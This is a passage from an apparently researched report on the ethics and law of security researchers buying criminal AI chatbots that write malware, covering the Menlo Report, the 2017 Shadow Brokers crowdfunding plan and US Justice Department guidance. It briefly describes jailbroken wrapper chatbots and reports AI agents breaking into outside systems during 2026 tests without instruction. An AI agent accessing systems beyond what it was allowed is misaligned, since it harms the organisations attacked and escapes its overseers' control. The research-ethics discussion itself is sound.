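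The Menlo group accepts that a platform's owner may sometimes consent on its customers' behalf when researchers can't practicably reach them. The AI developer could give that consent here, and could also cancel the charges. The team should stop until the developer agrees. The group adds that even a valid waiver of consent may leave researchers legally liable, because some laws require the permission of the person affected.

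Finally, before it pays, the team needs legal advice, a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, and a point at which it would abandon the study. For this project, that point could be a request from the developer to stop or the first sign of a stolen key.

#### Trade-offs the principles leave open

The fee is the clearest example. Beneficence does not require researchers to eliminate all harm. The Menlo group accepted, for instance, that a careful study of live malware may carry a small risk to outsiders. It placed defensible research somewhere between refusing every risk and ignoring risk altogether. That range is wide enough that two reasonable people could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether the findings are worth giving a criminal $100.

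Publication is harder still. In *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) explained that patients in a medical study usually belong to the group that will eventually benefit, whereas the subjects of security research are often criminals and their tools, so what helps the subjects may hurt everyone else. A report that a chatbot's malware fails in a particular way could deter potential buyers, or it could help the seller fix the flaw.

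The companion to the Menlo Report suggests asking who is likely to act on the information first. If the tool is a wrapper on a commercial model, the model's developer can close the seller's accounts before the paper appears, so advance notice helps a lot. It helps much less if the seller runs an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the seller's copy. Findings that are safe to publish about one chatbot might therefore be unwise to publish about another.

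The fourth principle asks researchers to respect both the law and the public interest, which can conflict. When they do, *The Menlo Report* says researchers should have an ethically defensible justification and be prepared to accept the consequences. The BBC was in roughly this position. The report's advice may be morally sound, but following it is not a defence in court. Finn and Shilton conclude that the Menlo group left researchers, boards and conferences to deal with the conflict.

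### Enforcement, and the conference rules of 2026

Critics can fairly object that nobody has to follow the Menlo Report. The Menlo group deliberately recommended no enforcement mechanism. The Department of Homeland Security published the report in the Federal Register, the official journal in which US agencies propose rules, but never completed the rulemaking process.

The principles have had more force through academic conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work and committees can refuse a paper. Finn and Shilton list six conferences in security and network measurement that added ethics requirements between 2009 and 2017. Two did so before the final Menlo Report came out, although members of the group that wrote it were already active in the field. Finn and Shilton consider the report's direct influence hard to determine.

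USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading security conferences, required every paper for its August 2026 meeting to include an ethics appendix. By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, and the guidelines recommended the four Menlo principles as a starting point for it. Authors had to justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

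Several of the guidelines apply directly to buying a criminal AI tool. Neither ethics board approval nor a similar earlier study is enough to justify the work. Researchers who break a service's terms should at least have assessed the risks and concluded that breaking them was appropriate. Researchers must also consider their own team, including whether its most junior members were free to make decisions that were right for them. USENIX calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it. Under the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research.

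USENIX made the appendix optional for its 2027 conference, which was already taking papers in August 2026, but strongly encourages one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject it on those grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion and want the effort to go into work with new or substantial risks. Paying a criminal for an AI service and asking it for malware would surely carry such risks. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, another conference, expects authors to provide clear evidence that they followed ethical standards and may reject papers that raise significant ethical or legal concerns, according to its 2027 *Ethics and Etiquette* page.

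These rules have consequences for academics, but reviewers apply them only after the team has paid the seller and the chatbot has written the malware. Rejecting the paper may deter the next team, or it may only keep a careless study from public view.

### Boards, companies and the problem of weighing harms

An ethics board can intervene before the purchase, but it may not understand the proposed research. The Menlo group acknowledged that boards with little technical expertise might wrongly exempt a risky study from review. One member told Finn and Shilton that boards had approved work that might have broken the law.

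In the companion to the Menlo Report, Bailey and colleagues cite the US committees that oversee research with viruses and other biological hazards as a possible model. These committees include more specialists than an ordinary ethics board and review projects more often. The lead scientist takes part, and the precautions depend on how dangerous the material is. A similar committee for AI tools might approve harmless questions to a chatbot, set conditions on requests for malware and refuse tests that produce sexual images of real people. But Bailey and colleagues suggested only that something like this might eventually be possible. The Menlo group expects researchers to explain the risks to their board, so the board has to rely on the people it is supposed to check for its understanding of those risks.

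Review boards and conferences mostly have no authority over companies. The Menlo group wrote for corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, but US law requires board review mainly for federally funded research. Dittrich and colleagues noted in 2009 that security professionals answer principally to their employers' policies and their contracts. This matters here because the security companies that test criminal chatbots generally publish the results on their own websites. A company could fill in a table like the one above and publish it with its findings, but the Menlo framework doesn't force it to, and none of the later guidance really solves this problem.

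The framework also lacks a common scale for weighing harms. Bailey and colleagues developed a worksheet, the Ethical Impact Assessment, that helps up to a point. For each stakeholder, researchers consider matters such as consent, harms, benefits and legal compliance at three stages of a study: collecting information, using it and disclosing it. This makes gaps easier to spot and studies easier to compare, but the worksheet has no rule for how much any harm should count. Its designers also warn that it may be too coarse for research on large-scale computer crime.

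The assessors applied the Menlo Report to the Storm study retrospectively. They found that the researchers should have consulted their ethics board before starting, and questioned whether they should have told people who clicked through to their imitation websites about the deception. These criticisms are useful, although one of the assessors had advised the Storm team.

The assessment was weaker on the police. It recorded that the researchers had no reason to believe they were interfering with an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the raid that, by Savage's account, nearly happened. Someone outside the project might have asked more about this, so a team planning to buy a chatbot could have an outsider fill in the worksheet independently and compare the two versions before paying the seller.

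## The 2017 plan to buy stolen hacking tools by crowdfunding

The Menlo principles leave researchers to decide whether a finding is worth paying a criminal for. In 2017, security researchers argued about this in public for two days. The stolen tools cost far more than a chatbot subscription, and the seller's previous release had helped cause a worldwide attack.

### The offer and the campaign

The Shadow Brokers were an anonymous group that appeared in August 2016 with hacking tools apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They tried to auction the tools for 10,000 bitcoin, received 1.76 and gave up. In April 2017 they released a batch for free, including EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows. On 12 May someone used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and forced some British emergency rooms to turn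 patients away.

On 30 May the group announced the terms of a monthly subscription. Anyone who paid 100 Zcash, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency, during June would receive a link and a password between 1 and 17 July, according to The Washington Times (2017). Press reports put the price at $20,000 to $24,450, largely because the value of Zcash was changing that week. The group had earlier hinted at ways to break into browsers, phones and Windows 10, but now said it hadn't decided what to send.

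The same day, Matthew Hickey, co-founder of the British security company Hacker House, and a researcher known as x0rz started a campaign on the fundraising site Patreon to raise $25,000. They planned to subscribe, examine the files and warn the makers of any vulnerable products before publishing what they had learned. In their appeal, quoted in Network World's *Crowdfunding campaign to buy stolen NSA hacking tools from Shadow Brokers* (2017), they called this "a harm reduction exercise" and offered to drop the plan if the NSA would disclose what it had lost.

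The organisers cancelled the crowdfunding on 1 June, after 40 people had given $3,900, according to Threatpost (2017). In Hickey's Twitter poll, 52% of 1,841 voters had supported the purchase.

Both men gave legal reasons for cancelling. Hickey's statement mentioned only "some form of legal complications" and named no law. He also said he had learned that the group was linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, as SecurityWeek's *Crowdfunding for Acquiring Shadow Brokers Exploits Canceled* reported. The group denied any Russian connection. Buyers who pay an anonymous seller cannot rule out breaching sanctions law, a risk the US Department of Justice covered in its 2020 guidance on such purchases. Hickey told Threatpost that the ethical debate had also played a part. Because x0rz thought the group wanted attention more than money, he expected it to release the files anyway.

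### The argument at the time

Hickey mainly argued that criminals might buy the tools whatever researchers did. He asked Motherboard, in *Hackers Are Crowdfunding Cryptocurrency to Buy Alleged NSA Exploits*, whether it was better for everyone to know about a tool or for only one's adversaries to have it. Crowdfunding would also let small companies and individuals pool their money for a subscription none could afford alone, according to the appeal. Christian Vezina, head of information security at VASCO Data Security, said this might "help level the playing field between the good and bad guys", in a SearchSecurity article reposted by Bulwrk (2017).

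Hickey also had doubts. "Endorsing criminal conduct by paying would be the wrong message to send," he said, although he thought $21,000 was a small price for avoiding another WannaCry.

In the same SearchSecurity article, Mounir Hahad of Cyphort Labs said researchers should not crowdfund any criminal activity, "period". The researcher Kevin Beaumont said, "Individuals and corps funding criminals is insane," according to the BBC's *'Cash for hacks' crowd-funding campaign abandoned*. Alan Woodward, a security adviser, admitted he would like to see the files but thought paying "would encourage further such thefts", according to Political Filth (2017), a blog that reposted a round-up of reactions.

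Other critics doubted that the money would buy anything useful. In Sophos' *Hackers shelve crowdfunding drive for Shadow Brokers exploits*, the company's technology chief, Joe Levy, asked what subscribers would do if nothing arrived, since they would have no ombudsman to complain to. BlackBerry's *Dump-ster Fire as a Subscription* (2017) argued that the money would be better spent on advertising the dangers of not installing security updates.

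WannaCry supports BlackBerry's view. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and many victims had not installed the update. An earlier warning might not have helped them much. Buying the next release could have helped with a flaw that the manufacturer didn't know about, but nobody outside the group knew whether it still had any such flaws.

A subscriber's later complaint also weakens the case for paying. The subscriber, who used the name fsyourmoms, complained of paying 500 Monero, another cryptocurrency, worth roughly $22,000, and receiving a single tool that worked only on a computer someone had already broken into. The pseudonymous researcher wh1sks (2017) verified the payment in *Cryptographic proof that one of TheShadowBrokers' Monthly Dump Service customers left them negative feedback*, using a secret key that the subscriber had published.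 Only the subscriber's word supports the rest of the complaint, but if it is true and other buyers got the same, Hickey and x0rz would have bought very little warning.

A chatbot subscription costs much less, but it rarely reveals a flaw that somebody can fix before an attack. The buyer's most urgent finding is likely to be whose model produces the answers.

### What a payment does for a seller

People may object to funding criminals because it gives them money, shows demand for what they sell, boosts their reputation, affects prices or sets an example for other buyers. A payment can do little harm in one of these ways and serious harm in another.

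#### The money itself

By the end of May 2017, after nine months of trying to sell, the Shadow Brokers had taken in about 10.5 bitcoin, which was worth about $24,000 when they moved it. One subscription would have nearly doubled that total. The $277 ceiling in the spam study, by contrast, was trivial to the sellers.

The price of a month's access to an established criminal chatbot will usually be a negligible part of the operator's revenue. The first sale of a new brand may not be negligible, especially if the operator needs the money to pay the backend model's developer. Outsiders have revenue estimates for few of these brands, such as WormGPT, so a research team will often have to guess how much its payment matters.

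#### The signal of demand

A seller can tell that somebody wants the product, but not why. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, which tells people when their data has leaked, made this point about security companies that buy stolen data. *Buying Breached Data* (Dissent, 2021) quotes him as saying that people who defend the practice are "relying entirely on intent being the differentiating factor". Dissent, the pseudonymous author of DataBreaches.net, thinks even paying in a forum's tokens encourages more theft.

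This objection is strongest for stolen data, because the seller has to steal again to have something new to sell. A chatbot seller can serve another customer without a new theft, unless the service runs on stolen API keys. One more order makes little difference to a shop with hundreds of customers, but it matters much more if the seller is still deciding whether a product is worth building, or builds it because the researcher asked.

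In Nextgov's *Is it Ethical for These Researchers to Pay Hackers* (2017), Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach compared paying the Shadow Brokers to paying a kidnapper. A ransom may save one victim but encourage the kidnapper to take others. The comparison fits this case well because the group was selling to frightened defenders. It listed security companies and governments among its intended customers and told them to ask "Can my organization afford not to be first". The comparison is weaker for criminal chatbots, which are sold mainly to criminals, who would keep paying even if every researcher stopped. It would become stronger if sellers found that security companies were their most dependable customers.

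#### The seller's reputation

In 2016 a young Russian hacker asked the security company Hold Security for 50 roubles, less than a dollar, for a collection that turned out to hold 1.17 billion stolen records. The company refuses to pay for stolen data, so its researchers agreed instead to post favourable comments about the hacker on forums, and he gave them the records, according to Reuters' *Big Data Breaches Found at Major Email Services* (2016).

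This followed the company's rule about money but gave the hacker something probably worth more to him than 50 roubles, since favourable comments from apparent customers can help sell the next collection. A team can avoid most of this publicity by writing no review and leaving the product's name out of its paper, though a marketplace may still display the completed sale. An honest bad review, like the one from fsyourmoms, presumably hurts the seller.

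#### Prices

At the end of June 2017, the Shadow Brokers claimed "many many subscribers" and doubled the price to 200 Zcash, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Shadow Brokers’ Threaten to Dox Former NSA Hacker*. They later asked for 16,000 Zcash, about $3.9 million, IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers are back teasing new leaks* reported. But Motherboard reported that wh1sks had used public transaction records to identify five subscribers and estimate that the group had received at most $88,000 in Monero by early August. The group could have sent itself some of that money to fake sales, as wh1sks acknowledged in IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers have allegedly already made nearly $90,000*.

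Hickey predicted that a purchase by researchers would lower the price, since no criminal would pay $22,000 for tools that defenders also had. A sale of stolen data provides some evidence for this. In *The impact of “Have I been pwned” on the data breach marketplace*, Hunt describes records from the web host 000webhost on sale for $1,500. Shortly after he made the breach public, the price fell by 90%. But Hunt had paid nothing for his copy, and he had warned thousands of the people affected. Publicity probably lowered the price, which a secret purchase would not have done.

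Access to a chatbot doesn't lose its value in this way, because a seller's customers don't need it to be secret. A jailbreak may lose its value once the model's developer blocks it. Buying one subscription at a fixed price should not noticeably raise or lower prices, but researchers who bid against criminals for the only copy of something would drive its price up.

#### The example for other buyers

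Hickey said that companies already paid for malware samples and exploits behind closed doors. *Companies are Buying Stolen Data from Criminals* (Information Security Buzz, 2016) supports his point, as it covered a newspaper report that PayPal and others bought stolen data. Publishing a purchase lets outsiders check how carefully it was done, but it also sets more of a precedent than a private purchase does. The next team may copy the payment and leave out the legal advice and the limits, so a paper that reports a purchase should report those too.

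### If a hundred teams each buy once

Suppose a hundred research teams each paid $100 for a month of a service with about 200 paying users, like the leaked "hacker AI". Together they would pay $10,000 and make up a third of its customers, although each team could truthfully call its own payment small.

Security companies have made similar purchases. WeLeakInfo sold access to more than 12 billion stolen records until law enforcement closed it in January 2020. *Buying Breached Data*, G5 Cyber Security's summary of an article by the journalist Jeremy Kirk, reports that leaked payment data showed about 141 information security companies had paid the site between $2 and $1,000 each. Some of their payments were the highest it received. A single $2 payment surely made no difference, but together these companies were a real part of the site's market.

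Later purchases usually teach researchers less than the first. The first team may identify the backend model, and the hundredth will mostly confirm it unless the service has changed. By then, the seller has collected a hundred fees, can point to a hundred completed sales and has a reason to raise the price, and buying has become normal practice.

Spreading the purchases over a hundred sellers would remove most of the problem for the large brands, but could worsen it for small sellers, where a researcher might be the only customer that month. Before paying, a team should ask who else has bought from the same seller and whether those buyers would share what they found.

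### Substitutes for a purchase

A team that needs evidence about a particular product should look for a free sample, then an existing copy, then leaked code, and only then consider sharing a purchase. If the team only wants to know what AI can do for a criminal, it can skip these steps and use an open-weight model.

Free samples are the closest substitute, since the product comes from the seller. But they don't show whether the seller delivers what people pay for, and they may be weaker than the paid version, or better if the seller uses them as bait. A sample given in return for praise isn't really free, as the Hold Security case shows. Curated Intelligence's *Assessing the state of breached data search services* (2021) makes a similar distinction for stolen data. Curated Intelligence expects security companies to collect what criminals release to everyone, but not "private dumps", so that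 they don't support the trade.

The police or other researchers may already hold a copy of the tool. Barratt and colleagues tested drugs that police had bought, and Hunt relies on people who send him stolen data without charge. Sharing a copy works for a program that runs on the customer's own machine. For a chatbot on the seller's server, the holder can usually share only a record of old questions and answers. Researchers who receive that record can't ask their own questions or see what the service does today, and they depend on whatever the first holder chose to keep.

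Leaked source code can reveal more than a subscription would, including the backend model, the hidden instructions and sometimes the number of paying customers. But the code may be outdated, incomplete or altered. If the backend model runs on another company's servers, the code alone won't show how good the answers are. Leaks can also contain customers' personal data, which the team has to protect.

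In a shared purchase, one team pays and several use the results. They agree on the questions beforehand and save every answer. The teams still get direct evidence about the product, and pay one fee instead of a hundred, but they lose independent confirmation because a mistake by the buying team affects everyone's findings. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently the next day.

The shared purchase that Hickey and x0rz were organising shows how such a plan can go wrong. Backers who gave $500 or more were to receive copies of the malware, although one of the organisers said that only well-known security experts would get them. The public appeal also gave the sellers publicity before anyone had paid them. A small group of laboratories could share a chatbot subscription quietly and circulate only the answers each needs. As another safeguard, Hickey had considered releasing the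 money only if the Shadow Brokers let researchers check the data first and disclosed the flaws privately. That would have dealt with Levy's worry about paying for nothing, but not with the objection to paying criminals.

Where researchers may legally have one, an uncensored open-weight model is the best choice for testing whether AI can write working malware. They can repeat a test as often as they like, and others can check the result on the same model. But these tests give no evidence about the criminal product on sale.

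## The US Justice Department's 2020 guidance on buying from criminal markets

When Matthew Hickey cancelled the Shadow Brokers purchase in 2017, he did not name a law that it might have broken. Other security companies were unsure too, and some asked the US government what they could lawfully do in criminal markets. The Department of Justice responded with *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), which its Cybersecurity Unit wrote with help from the FBI, the Secret Service and the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The guidance covers only US federal criminal law as of February 2020.

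The department assumed that the researcher works in private-sector security, is subject to US law, enters forums only in ways their operators allow and wants the information only for legitimate cybersecurity. Law360's *A DOJ Demonstration of Shrewd Dark Web Data-Mining* (2020) pointed out that changing any of these assumptions can change the legal conclusions. The department didn't discuss universities, but the criminal laws it described apply to academics too.

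| Activity | Legal risk, according to the department | Main laws | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a forum | Practically none | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; Wiretap Act | Getting in with stolen credentials or through a security hole; intercepting messages |
| Asking questions | Marginal, if the questions are general | State solicitation laws; aiding and abetting; conspiracy | Appearing to ask somebody to commit a crime |
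| Exchanging information | High without great care | Aiding and abetting; conspiracy | Giving help that works; agreeing that a crime should happen |
| Buying stolen data | Low for the data's owner or the owner's agent | Access device fraud; theft of trade secrets; sanctions and terrorism laws | Knowing that the data is someone else's; intending to misuse it; a prohibited seller |
| Buying vulnerabilities or malware | Low without criminal intent | Wiretap Act; sanctions and terrorism laws | Software designed mainly for secret interception; a prohibited seller |

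### Reading, asking and exchanging information

For a researcher who only reads forum posts, nearly all the legal risk comes from how they gain access. Using an invented name is fine, but using a real person's name without permission may not be, and falsely claiming to be a US official is a federal crime. Some forums require newcomers to hand over malware or stolen personal data to prove that they are criminals, which could put a researcher in legal jeopardy.

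The Department of Justice was concerned that researchers who ask questions on a criminal forum could be investigated, as well as convicted. Agents watching the forum may not be able to tell a researcher from a customer. Solicitation means asking someone to commit a specific crime, so a general question about how a tool works is much safer than a request for someone to use it. Few federal laws punish soliciting a computer crime, but many state laws might, and a request can also lead to a charge of aiding and abetting or conspiracy.

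A researcher who exchanges information with criminals may win their trust and learn more, but is also much more likely to help them. Under federal aiding and abetting law, a person who takes a step that furthers a crime, intending to make the crime easier, can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it, even if the step itself is lawful. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person has the required intent if they take an active part in a criminal venture with full knowledge of the circumstances, even if they don't agree with every aspect of it.

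The department gave the example of a researcher who advises forum members about malware, knowing that the advice will help them break into a network. If they break in, the researcher may have committed a crime even without intending to help with that particular break-in. A good motive therefore doesn't establish a lack of criminal intent, because a researcher who helps a criminal only to study him may still have helped knowingly.

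The general federal conspiracy statute applies when two or more people agree to commit a federal crime and one of them takes a step towards it, even a lawful one. The crime itself need not happen. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, has its own conspiracy provision, which the department says requires only the agreement. Researchers who intend no crime and have not agreed to one are not conspirators, but investigators will judge their intent partly from circumstantial evidence, and a chat log full of feigned enthusiasm could look incriminating.

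### Buying stolen data

A company that buys back its own stolen data, or a security company that does so with the owner's permission, usually runs little risk of federal prosecution. But the file may also contain other victims' data. The department advised a buyer who discovers this to store the extra data securely without reading it and promptly contact the police or the data's owner. The buyer should not demand payment or a contract before returning the data, because the owner could see that as extortion.

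The kind of data matters because different statutes require different kinds of intent. Crimes involving stolen passwords and card numbers generally require an intent to defraud, which a researcher lacks. Trade secret crimes involve knowing that the information was stolen, using it to benefit someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that this will hurt the owner. A trade secret's owner can also sue, even if prosecutors decline the case.

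These rules would matter to a team that bought stolen access to an AI service, such as another customer's session cookie. Knowingly buying it without the customer's permission is riskier than receiving it by accident, and using it raises further problems.

### Buying malware, and the two exceptions

The Department of Justice wrote that "the mere purchase of security vulnerabilities or malware is not generally illegal" when the purchase stands alone and is made without criminal intent. Security researchers buy information about vulnerabilities so that manufacturers can fix them, and malware so that antivirus programs can recognise it. Selling either to support crime is a federal crime, so a sale can be illegal for the seller even when it is legal for the buyer.

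The department added that prosecutors had not typically charged people who merely tried to buy a vulnerability or their own stolen data. It did not say the same about malware, and it made no promise about future cases.

#### Devices for secret interception

The first exception comes from the Wiretap Act, which prohibits intentionally possessing a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Some malware fits this description. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed a civil claim against the maker of a program that a husband used to capture his wife's messages.

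Under this law, the buyer's reasons offer much less protection than usual. The text the department quoted concerns what the software is for and what the buyer knew about it, and does not require a plan to spy on anyone. The department recommended coordinating with law enforcement before any transaction involving malware that the law might cover.

#### Sellers whom nobody may pay

The second exception concerns the seller. A buyer who provides material support to a US-designated foreign terrorist organisation commits a crime if they know of the designation or of the group's terrorism, even if they do not intend to further that terrorism. Sanctions are a more likely problem. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the government forbids transactions with particular people and organisations, including some it has sanctioned for cybercrime.

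Breaking these sanctions is a crime only if it is wilful, which would be hard to prove against someone who knew the seller only by a nickname. But the Treasury can also impose civil penalties under strict liability, even if the buyer didn't know who the seller was. A researcher who sends $100 to an anonymous Telegram account could owe a penalty if the account's owner turns out to be on the sanctions list.

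The Treasury publishes a searchable sanctions list, but a search for a forum nickname may find nothing. The Justice Department suggested a compliance programme that includes sanctions checks, which may make civil liability less likely but does not rule it out. A buyer can also ask the Treasury for a licence or, if something has gone wrong, report the payment voluntarily.

In 2026 the US government added dealers in hacking tools to its sanctions list. In February it sanctioned the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* announced sanctions on Yegeniy Silayev, a seller of "cryptors", which disguise malware as safe programs. SC Media's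 *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) reported in July that the sanctions prohibit transactions with him. A security company might well want to buy a cryptor to learn how to detect the malware it hides, but since July, buying one from Silayev could bring a penalty, even if he sold it under another name.

### The practical advice

Much of the department's advice is about not helping criminals and being able to prove it. Researchers should give criminals no true and useful information that could advance a crime, even when a forum demands it as proof of good faith. They should work with their lawyers to write rules of engagement, record their plans in advance, and keep records of what they did and how they gathered and used the information. If the police investigate, these records can help distinguish a company's research from an employee's private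 crime.

The Department of Justice also recommended that researchers build a relationship with their local FBI or Secret Service office before starting, and promptly report any current or planned computer crime they uncover. The near-raid on the Storm researchers' machine room shows why early contact with law enforcement matters.

Researchers should talk to criminals only from well-secured computers that are not connected to their company's network. A seller may supply a file that attacks the buyer, or take the money and send nothing, knowing that the buyer may be reluctant to complain to the police.

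Law360 suggested encouraging staff to stop and ask a lawyer whenever they are in doubt, which the department had left out. No written plan can predict every message from a criminal. The security company Recorded Future warned that mistakes could lead to large fines and up to 20 years in prison under the relevant statutes, according to Dark Reading's *Why Threat Intelligence Gathering Can Be a Legal Minefield*. A careful researcher is unlikely to face anything close to that maximum, but it explains why companies bring in lawyers early.

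### Applying the guidance to criminal AI tools

The department's paper predates criminal chatbots and does not mention AI. The following analysis of how its reasoning might apply to them is not settled law.

#### Is a chatbot subscription a purchase of malware?

Subscribing to a criminal AI tool probably doesn't count as buying malware, at least at the time of payment, because the customer is buying access to a service that may write malware later if somebody asks. That would change if the seller supplied a program that was itself malicious, or included ready-made malware with the subscription.

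For most purposes, it makes little difference whether a criminal chatbot is labelled malware. If buying finished malware is generally lawful without criminal intent, it would be odd to treat buying access to a chatbot more severely. The sanctions exception applies to both purchases. Taking a free sample may still violate sanctions law, which restricts dealings as well as payments.

The label matters more under the Wiretap Act. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to describe as primarily useful for secret interception, even if its advertisement mentions spyware. But a researcher who gets it to write a working program that secretly copies somebody's messages may then possess a prohibited device. Locking the file away makes it safer, but the researcher still possesses it. A team can usually avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of malware, such as a program that encrypts files, which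 would also show whether the chatbot's safeguards are gone. If the study needs spyware, the team should talk to law enforcement before sending the prompt.

A prompt is probably not solicitation, because it doesn't ask another person to commit a crime. A private message asking the seller to write custom malware might count. It is therefore safer for a researcher to use the product as sold than to order extra features.

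#### Could payment, praise or a bug report aid a crime?

Any subscription fee helps the seller, so in principle paying it could be the act that aiding and abetting requires. But an ordinary payment can hardly be enough on its own, since the department called malware purchases generally lawful. The buyer must also intend to make the seller's crimes easier, and an ordinary buyer does not. That argument would be weaker for a researcher who paid in advance for a product that the seller could not otherwise afford to build.

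A positive review is riskier than a payment because its purpose is to bring in other customers. Suppose a researcher praises a malware-writing tool only to get a free month from the seller, but knows that the praise may persuade criminals to buy it. A prosecutor could argue that the researcher knowingly took part in the seller's business. The defence would answer that the researcher never meant to increase sales, and might well win. Still, the department advised against doing anything that furthers the criminal aims of others on a forum, so a company following its advice would have to refuse the deal that Hold Security accepted in 2016.

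How much a bug report helps criminals depends on its content. Telling the seller that the payment page is broken does little to help anyone commit crimes. Telling him that his chatbot's malware fails on current versions of Windows, and why, comes close to the department's own example of technical advice. So does reporting that the chatbot still refuses certain requests, because the seller could use the report to improve the jailbreak. Whether such a report is a crime would depend on the researcher's intent and on whether somebody went on to commit an offence with the improved tool, but it would help the seller either way. A research team should record the fault, accept that it has paid for a poor product and tell the backend model's developer instead.

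#### What if the tool attacks somebody during a test?

US hacking law generally punishes intentional access without authorisation. In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody at the companies had told them to attack anyone. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reported that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit, would not look to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in privacy and AI, replied that after several such incidents a company could hardly say it didn't know what its agents might do.

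Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a researcher who connected a criminal hacking agent to the open internet. The AI companies were testing general-purpose models, whereas the researcher would have bought a tool that its seller advertised for breaking into computers.

### What the guidance does not cover

The Department of Justice limited its paper to federal criminal law and did not focus on lawsuits, state law, foreign law or possible regulatory restrictions. WilmerHale warned in *Justice Department Issues Guidance on Online Intelligence Gathering for Cybersecurity* that a purchase could break US state laws on receiving stolen property or possessing certain personal information. In some other countries, obtaining the tool may itself be an offence.

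According to a footnote, the paper has no legal force and gives researchers no rights, so a defendant could not demand an acquittal by showing that they had followed it. The department also warned that small changes in the facts could substantially alter its analysis.

The department's guidance excludes forums that trade in child sexual abuse material or illegal drugs. Applying its reasoning about good intentions to forums that trade in child sexual abuse material would be dangerous, because knowingly possessing that material, or intentionally accessing it online, is a federal crime. A team that wanted to test a "nudifying" app could not rely on the department's statement about buying malware.

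### The 2022 policy on good-faith security research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced a new policy for prosecutors considering charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It replaced a 2014 policy and for the first time directed prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The full text is section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, which contains the department's rules for federal prosecutors.

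Under this policy, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of the type of device or service they accessed, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not count as good faith. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against a charge, they must at least inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before bringing one.

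The policy fits some studies of AI tools better than others. A team investigating how a wrapper gets past a commercial model's safeguards can reasonably say it is examining a security flaw and its findings will help protect the model. A team measuring whether a chatbot writes better malware than its rivals would have more trouble saying which flaw it is investigating. But that team may not need the policy, because its access to the seller's computer is authorised if the seller gave it an account and it uses only that account.

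The policy is more useful when a researcher breaks terms of service. In 2020 the department warned that entering a forum against its rules could raise questions under the Act. Since 2022 it has held that violating the terms of a service open to the public, including one with automatic paid registration, is not enough for a charge of exceeding authorised access. A researcher who breaks the seller's rules by asking Xanthorox for a phishing page is therefore unlikely to face that charge. An invitation-only forum that vets its members is less clearly a service open to the public.

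The department treats access as unauthorised once a company has expressly withdrawn permission, for example in a clear written demand to stop. It also says prosecutors may charge people who knowingly enter someone else's account, so a researcher's legal position changes once they discover that a chatbot runs on a stolen key.

The policy covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It does not protect against Wiretap Act charges or sanctions penalties, the two exceptions most likely to affect a buyer of malware. Like the 2020 paper, it creates no enforceable rights. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* cautioned that the policy also has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA, so an AI developer could still sue.

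### Whether either text had changed by December 2026

Both texts appeared to be current in early December 2026. The 2020 paper is labelled "Version 1.0", and there was no sign of a second version. The Department of Justice's *Cybersecurity Unit* still listed it on its page in December 2025. The charging policy was still in the Justice Manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022, although the department has moved its 2022 press release about the policy to an archive with a warning that the information may be outdated. The policy's charging rules matched the version first issued, and Johnson quoted them as current in October.

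In *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, Dille (2026) reported in November that the task force would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. On 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memorandum supplements the department's existing guidance on corporate compliance, but not the 2020 paper or the 2022 policy.

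The memorandum creates no new legal obligations, and Blanche wrote that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense". But it tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people instructed an AI system to do and what the system did. A security company investigated for testing a criminal chatbot could face the same question. It can't expect the seller to have kept an honest log, so it needs to keep its own record of every prompt and answer.

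## Laws under which obtaining the tool is itself an offence

The US Justice Department considers merely buying malware to be generally lawful. Many other countries make it an offence to obtain a hacking tool for criminal use, even if nobody ever uses it. Most of these offences depend on the buyer's intent, so an honest researcher usually has a good defence. Good intentions are much less of a defence under laws on child sexual abuse images.

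### Hacking tools

Many national laws on hacking tools follow Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The article requires countries to punish people who produce, sell, import, distribute or "procure for use" a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers, intercepting communications, or damaging data or systems. The same applies to passwords, access codes and similar data that give access to a computer.

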